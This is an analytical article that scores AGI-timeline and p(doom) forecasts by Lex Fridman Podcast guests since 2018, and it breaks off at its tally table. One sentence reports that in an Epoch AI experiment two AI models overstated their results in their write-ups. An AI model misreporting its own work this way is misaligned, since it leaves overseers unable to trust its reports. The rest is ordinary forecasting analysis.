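# Forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe by Lex Fridman Podcast guests since 2018, and how they have fared

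## How can forecasts made in conversation be scored?

The *Lex Fridman Podcast* is a long-form interview show hosted by Lex Fridman, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It grew out of an MIT course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Fridman says at the start of episode 1, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology. My Podcast Data's *Lex Fridman Podcast* gives the episode's date in the podcast feed as August 26, 2018. By March 2026 the show had reached episode 494, an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

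Since 2018, Fridman has repeatedly asked AI researchers and company heads when machines will match human intelligence and whether those machines might destroy humanity. The answers are public and dated, and some guests have come back years later to answer again. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

AGI means, roughly, an AI that matches humans across most mental work. Fortune (2026) noted that the definition is unsettled, and the guests' versions differ widely. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets what he calls a high bar in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. His AGI would have all the cognitive functions of the brain, without the odd gaps in today's systems. He would test it on tens of thousands of tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He would also look for a feat on the scale of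 deriving relativity from what physicists had written by 1900. With Huang, Fridman used a very different test, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI was already here. An AI could pass that test and fail Hassabis's badly, so Huang's "now" and a later date from Hassabis need not conflict.

The other term, p(doom), is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Fridman's wording has changed from guest to guest. In *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he explained it to Google's chief executive as the chance that AGI, and then far more capable successors, "might destroy all of human civilization". People often give the number without a time limit, which makes it nearly useless for scoring.

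### The transcripts

The episode list on the Lex Fridman Podcast site links to official transcripts starting with episode 385, in 2023. The Pichai, Hassabis and Huang transcripts each include a notice that they are human-made and may contain errors.

Transcript errors can change a forecast's meaning. The Pichai transcript prints one passage about p(doom) twice, in a highlight at the top and in the body of the conversation. In the body, Pichai says he is optimistic and adds, "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The highlight has "but that doesn't mean" just before that sentence, which, read literally, reverses it. His next words, about his faith in humanity rising to the moment, fit the body's version better, but only the recording can settle which version is correct.

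The main source for the early years is *Lexicap*, an archive of machine-made transcripts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy produced it by running the podcast's audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, and it covers episodes 1 to 325, with a few missing. Some of Whisper's errors are harmless, such as "Tagmark" for Tegmark and "quirks" for quarks. But the transcripts also lack speaker labels, so readers have to work out from context whether Fridman or the guest is talking. Fridman often names dates himself, and a reader could mistake one of his for the guest's forecast.

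The gap between the two sets includes the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Lex Fridman Podcast's page for episode *#368*, with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists an "AGI Timeline" chapter almost three hours in, but no transcript. The podcast's list also has no transcript for number 371, Tegmark's third appearance, or for number 383, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, which also has a chapter on AGI timelines. Quotations from these conversations have to come from the recordings or from other people's transcripts.

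### What counts as a forecast

No scored list of these forecasts seems to exist, so the ones assessed here are a selection from transcripts, and another reader would probably have picked a somewhat different set. A statement qualifies if a guest made it on the podcast, in an episode with a known date, and it concerns the arrival of AGI, a specific thing machines would or would not be able to do, or the chance of an AI catastrophe. Fridman's own predictions are excluded. Remarks a guest made elsewhere can help show a change of mind, but they are not scored.

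Each forecast needs five entries:

1. The date on which the guest said it.
2. The claim, as close to the guest's words as possible.
3. The guest's own definition of AGI, or of whatever else the claim is about.
4. The deadline, meaning the date by which the thing will, or will not, have happened. When a guest says "by" a bare year, the forecast runs to December 31 of that year.
5. The confidence that the guest stated, if any.

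Hassabis's 2025 answer, a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, fills all five, which is rare in conversation. For comparison, Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) summarizes a disagreement on his own podcast between the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. They disagreed about how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AIs more competent than any human expert by the start of 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. People may still argue in 2029 about what counts as "more competent", but they will know what each man predicted.

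Once a forecast has its entries, it gets a verdict. It is right or wrong if events have settled it, and late if the predicted event happened after the deadline. Late forecasts are wrong, but they are counted separately because a guest who missed by a year understood more than one who predicted something that never happened. A forecast is open while its deadline lies ahead and its outcome is unsettled. A statement cannot be scored if it has no deadline, no testable event or no agreed definition.

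Many statements fall into that last class, including some that sound like bets. In 2023 Fridman told Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, that he believed AI would create more jobs than it takes. Netanyahu, who had just said he would bet the other way, answered, "Write that down and we'll check it." They agreed that they would see "in a few years". Neither prediction can be scored, because neither man said how many years, in which country, or how to decide whether AI had created or destroyed a given job.

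### "By" and "not before"

Forecasts about arrival dates come in two forms, and time treats them differently. Google's two leaders supplied one of each in 2025. Hassabis gave his even chance of AGI by 2030, while Pichai thought the field would fall just short of that date. Stripped of their hedges, the two forms behave like this:

| What happens | "AGI by 2030" | "No AGI until after 2030" |
|---|---|---|
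| AGI arrives in 2028 | Right, and settled in 2028 | Wrong, and settled in 2028 |
| 2030 ends without AGI | Wrong, but only at the end of 2030 | Right, but only at the end of 2030 |
| AGI then arrives in 2033 | Changes from wrong to late | Stays right |

A forecast that something will happen by a given date can be scored as correct as soon as it happens, but as wrong only once the date has passed. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will not happen before a given date.

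This skews any count made in December 2026. If a forecast whose deadline is still ahead has already been settled, it must be either a hit for a guest who said "by" or a miss for a guest who said "not before". A tally that includes these early results will overstate the accuracy of guests who expected fast progress.

Counting only forecasts whose deadlines have passed creates the opposite bias, because most of those deadlines were short. Predicting AGI within five years is about the boldest forecast an optimist can make, while predicting that it won't arrive by then is usually a skeptic's safest. I don't think any single percentage avoids this problem. Forecasts that AGI will arrive by a given date and forecasts that it won't need separate counts, with the open forecasts shown beside them.

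### Scoring a probability

Calling a forecast right or wrong is crude when the guest gave odds. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in both cases. Hassabis's forecast was 50%, so it will score 0.25 when 2030 ends, whether or not AGI has arrived by his definition.

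If the true chance of an event is *t* and a forecaster says *p*, the average Brier score over many such events is (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is the penalty for misjudging the odds. It is zero only when *p* equals *t*, so the rule rewards people for saying what they really think. When *p* is one half, however, the total is 0.25 whatever the value of *t*, so the score can't distinguish a forecaster who has studied the subject for decades from one who is guessing.

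Hassabis's answer of 50% may still be exactly right. Checking it would require many of his 50% forecasts, to see whether about half came true, and the podcast has nowhere near enough of them.

Bolder forecasts are more informative, but one success at 90% is still weak evidence of skill, because a pure guesser gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A guest who always said 90% would score better on average than one who always said 50% only if more than 70% of the predictions came true. Erdil's 20% will score 0.04 if there is no intelligence explosion before 2029 and 0.64 if there is. Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" can't be scored exactly, but 60% would score 0.36 or 0.16 in the same two cases. One of the two men will score better, but that alone won't show who reasoned better, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

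Scores for the AGI forecasts are also hard to interpret because most of the forecasts concern the same event. If AGI arrives in 2029, every guest who said "by 2030" will be right, whether their reasons were good or bad, so ten correct forecasts would be much closer to one observation than to ten.

### The host's part

An interviewer can influence a forecast made in conversation. Fridman asked Pichai when he expected AGI and, before Pichai could reply, asked whether 2030 was a possibility. Pichai answered relative to that year, saying AGI would come slightly after it. He might have given a different date if Fridman had said 2040 or named no year. Psychologists call this pull toward a number already mentioned "anchoring", but the transcript gives no way to measure it here. Fridman also gave his own p(doom), about 10%, before asking for Pichai's, but Pichai gave no figure.

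Fridman told Hassabis, "you've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030". Hassabis corrected him, restating the estimate as a 50% chance. Scoring Hassabis on Fridman's wording would treat that probability as a flat prediction, which would be wrong if AGI did not arrive by 2030.

Huang's case is the most extreme, because the host also supplied the definition. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Fridman asked whether such an AI was five or 20 years away, and Huang said, "I think it's now." When pressed on whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was possible and noted that Fridman had said a billion but had not said "forever", so a company that was only briefly worth that much would count. Headlines presented the claim as an announcement that AGI had arrived, but Huang had accepted only one narrow test, interpreted generously. It therefore matters who first named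 the year and who defined the term, and a date the host proposed deserves less weight than one a guest volunteered.

Fridman also chooses who gets asked. The show began as the Artificial Intelligence podcast, and when he dropped AI from the name, he said on the show that he still wanted the top researchers in the field, but also people who had inspired him. That is a sensible way to book guests, but it favors famous people and those who enjoy talking about the future at length. Even if most guests expect AGI soon, most AI researchers may not.

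The mix of guests has also changed. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell dominated the first ten episodes, while the AI guests of 2025 and 2026 included the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. If the typical forecast date for AGI moved over those years, the change in guests could explain some of the movement. Comparing the same guest's answers to the same question years apart gives much better evidence of a change of mind.

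## When did guests expect AGI, and did their dates move?

Between March 2024 and March 2026, the heads of five AI and chip companies answered Fridman's question about AGI on the podcast. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. This is how their forecasts stood on December 6, 2026:

| Guest | Episode | Forecast | What the forecast was about | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
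| Yann LeCun, Meta | March 2024 | "At least a decade and probably much more" | Machines that understand the world, remember, reason and plan as well as people do | Not before March 2034 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | March 2024 | "Quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly sooner | Systems that people in 2024 would have found remarkable | End of 2029 | Cannot be scored |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2024 | 2026 or 2027 if progress continues in a straight line, but more likely a mild delay | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | End of 2027 for the straight line, none for the delay | Open |
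| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | Slightly after 2030 | No definition | Not before the end of 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | 50% chance by 2030 | All the brain's cognitive functions, with no obvious gaps | End of 2030 | Open |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March 2026 | "I think it's now" | Fridman's definition: an AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion | Already here | Cannot be scored |

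### What the guests were forecasting

Amodei's forecast had the nearest date and the most hedges of the four open forecasts. He dislikes the term AGI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he compares it to "supercomputer" in the 1990s, when computers kept getting faster but nobody could point to the day supercomputers arrived. He prefers "powerful AI". In the definition Fridman read out from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, can work alone for days or weeks, and can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of independent copies.

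Amodei got his date by extrapolating from recent progress. He put AI at roughly high-school level in 2022, undergraduate level in 2023 and close to PhD level in 2024. At that rate, powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called this "totally unscientific" and said he didn't fully believe it. Progress could slow if data ran short, if computing clusters couldn't get large enough, or if a disaster in Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. He thought a mild delay most likely, without saying how long, and he left some chance that powerful AI wouldn't arrive within a hundred years. He also predicted that people would quote the date without his caveats. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the extrapolated date will have been too early, but Amodei's best guess will have been about right.

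LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI would not be an event. Researchers would first need to build systems that learn from video how the physical world works, then add memory, reasoning and planning, and get all of it to work together. One missing piece was hierarchical planning, which breaks a large goal, such as a trip from New York to Paris, into smaller and smaller steps. LeCun said no AI had learned to do this without people designing the levels. He also expected problems nobody had met yet and thought the hardware was far behind. He estimated that matching the brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors, each using up to a kilowatt, while the brain runs on about 25 watts.

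LeCun also argued that intelligence is a collection of skills that nobody can rank on a single scale. This makes any date for "human-level" AI hard to interpret, including his own, because a machine could be far ahead of people in some skills and far behind in others for decades. Still, LeCun, then 63, saw a path to human-level AI and hoped to reach it before he retired.

Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he used to love guessing when AGI would come, but now thought the question "very poorly formed". So as not to dodge it entirely, he predicted "quite capable systems". Taken literally, that prediction has already come true, but it would have done so under almost any course of events, so he gets no credit for it.

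Altman's tests for AGI are more useful, though he put no date on them. He would look for a system that significantly raised the world's rate of scientific discovery, and for a major transition in the world, such as an economy that felt materially different. He did not expect the first AGI to produce a theory of everything in physics, or even to determine whether one exists. Hassabis wants to see a feat on the scale of deriving relativity, so Altman could announce AGI years before him even if neither changes his mind.

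Pichai said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the term AGI hardly mattered. He felt strongly that progress by 2030 would be dramatic and that society would be dealing with its good and bad consequences on a large scale. His forecast of AGI "slightly after" 2030 sets no latest date, so it will clearly be wrong if AGI comes early, but people could argue for years about whether AGI is too late to fit it.

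Huang claimed even less than he first seemed to. Fridman had introduced his test as an AI that could "essentially do your job", then described the billion-dollar company. Huang said yes to the company, but less than two minutes later he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he did not think AI could do his job. He had also said only that an AI-run company was possible, so the lack of one would not prove him wrong.

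### The guests' own tests in December 2026

The best evidence that AGI is close comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, The Decoder reported that month. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

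Altman's first test for AGI, a faster rate of discovery in the world, is partly met. Discovery has plainly sped up in mathematics, but mathematicians don't need laboratories. Amodei gave Fridman reasons to expect other sciences to lag. Living things are too complex to simulate well, so biologists must run experiments, and new drugs must go through clinical trials however clever their inventor is. Even if those sciences sped up too, Altman's second test, a changed economy, would remain.

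Hassabis set a harder standard. In July 2025, he said on the podcast that he didn't think any system had unequivocally shown big leaps rather than steady small improvements. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that this is no longer true. But Hassabis also wanted AI to come up with a new conjecture about physics or a game as deep and elegant as Go, and preferably several such feats in different fields. The famous proofs of 2026 settled questions that people had asked, some of them decades earlier. No game designed by AI has anything like the standing of Go, and players would need years to judge whether one deserved it.

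Hassabis also suggested, almost in passing, testing whether an AI could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller version of that experiment in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

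Anthropic's own figures look much more favorable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number may be unreliable. Even so, it is consistent with Epoch's result. Most research consists of small improvements, which Hassabis already thought AI was good at in 2025, and a model can lead much of that work without being able to invent a new method.

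Of the four open forecasts, this evidence most supports Amodei's. AI now does mathematics at the level he described, and his straight-line forecast still has almost 13 months to run. The proofs are weak evidence against LeCun's forecast, because the abilities he said AI lacked were mostly about understanding and acting in the physical world. LeCun himself mentioned a better test, which is whether a car can teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can.

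### Did the dates move?

Hassabis is the clearest case of a guest whose date has not moved. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, from July 2022, he wanted to move on from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and instead check whether AI reached human level on thousands, perhaps millions, of tasks. By 2025 he had added the panel of experts and the specific feats of invention to his definition, but its core was the same.

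His dates outside the podcast fit too. In May 2023, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023), which meant 2033 at the latest. Pichai recalled on the podcast that DeepMind had talked in 2010 of taking 20 years, which also points to 2030. Over 15 years, the expected wait shrank from 20 years to about five, while the date barely moved. DeepMind therefore hasn't kept AGI a fixed number of years away, though its date could still be wrong.

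The futurist Ray Kurzweil has been even more consistent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that by 2045 people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". He gave the same date for this transformation, which he calls the "singularity", in a 2005 book. His date for human-level AI is 2029. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that by then AI "will match any person".

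Elon Musk's date moved earlier. In May 2022, he posted on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In March 2024, he answered the Kurzweil clip by saying that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". The following month, he told the head of Norway's wealth fund that this would happen around the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2024). HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years" in the same interview, which extends the deadline to April 2026.

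Both dates passed before the Erdős result. Musk had also set a stricter test than mathematics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from November 2023, he says that an AI that cannot work out new physics is clearly not equal to humans. His 2024 forecasts look wrong by that standard, but he made them elsewhere, so they don't count toward the podcast's record.

Altman stopped guessing when AGI would arrive. In March 2023, he told Fridman that the most likely good outcome was a short wait for AGI followed by a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress once it arrived. A year later, he would talk only about capabilities. The change may be sensible, given how much people disagree about what AGI means, but it also means that listeners can no longer prove him wrong about when AGI will arrive.

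LeCun said on the podcast that he had been hearing for 12 or 15 years that AGI was just around the corner, and that the people who said so had been "systematically wrong". Critics of the AI companies often go further and say that the companies' leaders always predict AGI within a few years because that attracts money and nobody can check the prediction yet.

Amodei's statements are a good test of that charge because there are several of them:

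- In August 2023, he told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation.
- In November 2024, he gave Fridman 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI.
- In January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away.

The first forecast was about something much easier, which chatbots have arguably since managed, so it is little evidence of whether he moved the date for powerful AI. Between the other two forecasts, made 14 months apart, the near end of his range moved about a year later, from the start of 2026 to the start of 2027, as the critics would predict. The far end hardly moved, from the end of 2027 to January 2028. So far the critics' charge doesn't hold, because his original range has not run out. If he is still saying "one to two years"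 in early 2028, they will have been right about him.

### Company heads, academics and safety researchers

The company heads who gave a date put AGI between now and shortly after 2030. LeCun, who was also a professor at New York University, put it no earlier than 2034. A large survey is a better guide to researchers' views than LeCun alone, who also worked for Meta. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before, so researchers' dates were moving much faster than Hassabis's. The survey also predates AI's developments in 2026.

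People who work on AI safety often give dates closer to the companies'. Kokotajlo, who forecast an intelligence explosion, is an example. Some of the companies' sharpest critics expect AGI just as soon as the company heads do, so the heads' wish to promote their products can't be the only reason their dates are earlier than academics'.

Company heads do want to promote their products, though. Fortune noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when he has something to sell, and that he was selling the chatbot Grok. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. Even the doubts that several company heads volunteer, which are usually cited in their defense, can help them sell. Hassabis told Fridman it was about 50/50 whether AGI would need new breakthroughs or only larger versions of existing systems, and that Google DeepMind put about half its resources into each. He then helped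 his pitch by saying he would back his own researchers to make any breakthrough needed.

LeCun has a stake in the opposite answer. He was working on JEPA, a method that trains AI to predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel or word, and it matters most if today's language models fall short. In 2024 he responded that his team published its research, so outsiders could follow its progress. He has since left Meta to build a company around such ideas. Safety researchers, in turn, can be suspected of favoring near dates because these make their work look urgent. A strong reply in Kokotajlo's case is that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he was willing to give up his shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

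The wording of the question may matter more than any of these motives. Grace and colleagues asked both when machines would outperform people at every task and when they would be able to fully automate every human occupation. The questions sound similar, but the 50% date for the second was 2116, 69 years later than for the first.

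## Which forecasts have come due, and which were right?

The guests' AGI forecasts are still open or too vague to score, but events have settled six of their narrower predictions about AI. Elon Musk made three of these, all about Tesla's cars. Dario Amodei made two, and Yann LeCun made one.

### Amodei on coding

In November 2024, Amodei used a coding test called SWE-bench to show Fridman how fast AI was improving. In each task, an AI system gets the code of a public software project and a description of a real problem someone reported, and must write a fix that passes hidden checks. Amodei said that the best score had been 3 or 4% at the start of the year, and that Anthropic's newest model got about 50%. "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%," he said, adding that it might even be less.

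That made the deadline mid-November 2025, when the best models were still well short of 90%. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on SWE-Bench Verified (Pass@1)* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 74.9%. On November 24, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the new models that Anthropic and Google released in February 2026 did no better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, about five months after Amodei's deadline, scored 93.9%. AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026) calls this the first score above 90%.

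The trend he was extending was also less steep than it looked, because his two figures came from different versions of the test. The original has 2,294 problems, while a later version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 that human reviewers picked out as sound, according to the SWE-bench site. Codesota's *SWE-bench* dates the original to October 2023 and Verified to August 2024, so the 3 or 4% from early 2024 must be a score on the original. The 50% was a score on Verified. Removing unclear or unfair problems tends to raise scores, so some of the rise from 3% to 50% came from the change of test.

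Taken at face value, a rise of 47 points in ten months is 4.7 points a month. At that pace, the score would have reached 90% by late July 2025, so Amodei's "another year" already allowed for some slowing. The score actually rose about 2.5 points a month over the following year.

His best defense is that models did go on to solve nearly all of these problems, which matters more than their taking 17 months instead of 12. Anyone who expected them to stall at 50% was much further off. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, and the testing company Vals AI had stopped running *SWE-bench Verified* on new models because they all scored so high.

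However, a high score is weaker evidence of coding skill than it seems. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that the problems appear widely in public training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Scores also depend on the software that testers use to run a model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, uses only 484 of the 500 problems and a setup that Epoch significantly upgraded in February 2026. Neither point changes whether the forecast was right, because Amodei predicted a score and the gap in November 2025 was large.

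### Amodei on the cost of computing

Amodei also told Fridman how much he expected the leading companies to spend on the computing clusters that train their models. He put the scale then at $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025, said the companies "may" go above $10 billion in 2026, and thought that by 2027 they would probably have ambitions to build $100 billion clusters. He then added, "I think all of that actually will happen," which makes the whole list a forecast, including the 2026 figure he had qualified with "may."

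The part about 2025 was right, though "a few billion" was, if anything, too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the hardware in Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, had cost Musk's AI company, xAI, $7 billion.

Pilz and colleagues also found that the cost of the leading clusters was doubling every year. At that rate, the largest would have passed $10 billion before the end of 2025, so the forecast for 2026 is probably right too. But the $10 billion figure is extrapolated from a trend rather than based on an actual price, and the deadline is still a few weeks away, so the verdict is open.

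The 2027 part of Amodei's forecast can be read in two ways. If he meant only that companies would aim to build $100 billion clusters, the forecast soon came true. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years, although they meant to spread the money across several sites. If he meant that a company would build such a cluster, the forecast is not due for another year. Neither is his prediction that within two to three years clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies of a model at once.

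Altman made a much vaguer forecast on the same subject eight months earlier. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he says that computing power will be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the world's most precious commodity. Events since then fit that well enough, but unlike Amodei, he gave no date or amount, so his forecast cannot be scored.

### Musk on self-driving cars

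Musk's forecasts are about a single skill, driving. In episode 18 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Elon Musk* (April 2019), he complained that people confuse the narrow AI that steers a car with general intelligence, and he compared the difference to that between a toaster and a computer. He said AGI still needed a few key ideas but would arrive "very quickly". Under his distinction, a self-driving car would not be AGI, so Tesla's delays are weak evidence about when AGI will come, though they are better evidence about how reliable Musk's dates are.

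Fridman asked whether Tesla's system would continue to need human supervision. Musk replied that the car would have to check for the driver's hands on the wheel for at least six months or so. Taken literally, this means only that supervision would last until at least about October 2019, though it is easy to hear it as a promise of hands-free driving by then. The literal forecast was right, because drivers still had to supervise their Teslas that October. It deserves little credit, since it would also have been right if supervision had lasted another 50 years.

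A few minutes later he made the bolder claim that the system was improving so fast that a human who intervened would soon make the car less safe. He compared such a driver to an elevator operator, whom nobody would now trust with the lever. He thought intervening might become less safe by the end of 2019 and said "I'd be shocked if it's not next year", which made the deadline December 31, 2020.

Musk himself gave the best evidence that this was wrong. When he returned to the podcast in December 2021 (episode 252, *Elon Musk*), a year after the deadline, he said that drivers were still stepping in to stop the car from doing something dangerous, which means human intervention was still making Teslas safer.

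He then set a new date. Fridman asked when Tesla would solve "level four" driving, in which a car needs no human ready to take over, at least within a set area or set conditions. Musk said it was "looking quite likely that it will be next year", meaning by the end of 2022. Like Amodei, he was extending a trend, since drivers were intervening less and less often per million miles. He expected the system to have fewer accidents than the average human within the year.

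The same conversation contained reasons for doubt. Musk admitted that he had expected self-driving to be very hard and that it had turned out "way harder than even that". Tesla had also hoped to release version 11 of its software in 2021, but it needed fundamental rewrites and had slipped.

Musk missed the 2022 deadline too. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he was still only planning to launch unsupervised driving, in Austin, Texas, by that June. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June, but an employee rode in each car to stop it if necessary. Tesla began taking those employees out of some cars in January 2026. If that counts as level four, Musk was about three years late. Even that is generous, because he had been talking about customers' own cars, and a few taxis in one city are a much smaller achievement.

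Musk's usual defense, that regulators might hold things up, doesn't work for his two forecasts to Fridman, because both were about how safely the car could drive. In 2021 he said explicitly that Tesla would have to convince regulators after it had solved the problem. *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) reported him using the defense on another show two months before his first appearance on Fridman's podcast. He said Tesla would have the technology by the end of 2019, but that regulation could delay its release.

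Unlike Demis Hassabis, who has kept to about 2030 for AGI, Musk has moved his target date for self-driving cars. Between April 2019 and January 2025, it moved from the end of 2020 to mid-2025, a delay of four and a half years in less than six. He also made the target easier, from a car that would drive so well that a human taking over could only make things worse to a launch in one city.

Musk and Amodei both extended a trend, but Amodei missed by months and Musk by years, probably because their forecasts required such different levels of reliability. A model can fail one SWE-bench problem in ten and still score 90%. A car that mishandled even one junction in ten thousand would be dangerous, and Musk wanted Tesla's to be two or three times safer than a human driver. Each further improvement means dealing with rarer situations, which are harder to collect examples of.

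### LeCun on what text can teach

In episode 258, a month after Musk's second forecast, LeCun gave Fridman his explanation of why driving is so hard for machines. He said that a teenager already knows how objects behave and so can foresee what will happen if the car turns toward a cliff, but that a machine without this knowledge, learning by trial and error, would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

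LeCun was less successful when he applied the same reasoning to language models. He asked Fridman to imagine pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

People often retell the example with a phone on the table. That detail came from Fridman, who called the object a smartphone in his reply, but the retelling is otherwise accurate. The example was part of a considered argument. LeCun had just said that text contains only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know about the world. He also pointed out that researchers had spent 30 years trying to write down common-sense facts for computers, an effort he thought basically hopeless.

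A forecast of "never" can only be proven wrong, and LeCun's was within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily handle this kind of question by then. Readers can try the example on any current chatbot.

LeCun could argue that GPT-4 and its successors are not the text-only machines he had in mind, because they learned from images as well as text. That is a fair point about the newest models, but GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could already answer questions like this. He could also argue that later models may have learned the answer from transcripts and discussions of the podcast. A fairer test would change the details, for example by putting the object on wheels or jerking the table away very fast. Today's models cope with such variations too.

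LeCun's mistake was probably to assume that a text must state a fact before a model can learn it. Researchers who wrote down common sense by hand did have to state each fact, but a language model learns to predict what people write, and people write with the physical world in mind. A story in which someone shoves a desk and the lamp on it topples over makes sense only to a reader who knows that things on a desk move with it. Training a model to predict millions of such sentences pushes it to learn that rule, even if no text states it.

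By March 2024, LeCun was making a broader and more careful argument. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that language models don't really understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". He answered "most probably no" to the question of whether predicting words alone could give a machine a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that lets it predict the results of its own actions.

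He backed this up with a calculation:

- A large language model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes.

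The child has therefore received about 50 times as much data as the model. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, and I think his argument was stronger. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation in a few hundred words. Counting bytes doesn't show which source contains more usable knowledge.

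LeCun's point about action is stronger. He noted that language models could pass the bar exam but that no machine could learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher as quickly as a ten-year-old. Knowing that an object will move with a table is much easier than carrying a stack of plates across a kitchen. His later claim could still be right, but it has no deadline or agreed test, so it cannot be scored.

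Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was on the show in 2019, made a similar but more carefully worded criticism of language models. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes how he tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by having it complete statements about where someone grew up and which language they spoke. In its completions, a person from Hamburg spoke fluent English, and one from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Marcus concluded that the attempt to get knowledge from data alone had failed "so far", a qualifier that would have made LeCun's claim right. Marcus's conclusion doesn't count here because it was a verdict on GPT-2 and he made it outside the podcast.

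### The tally

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
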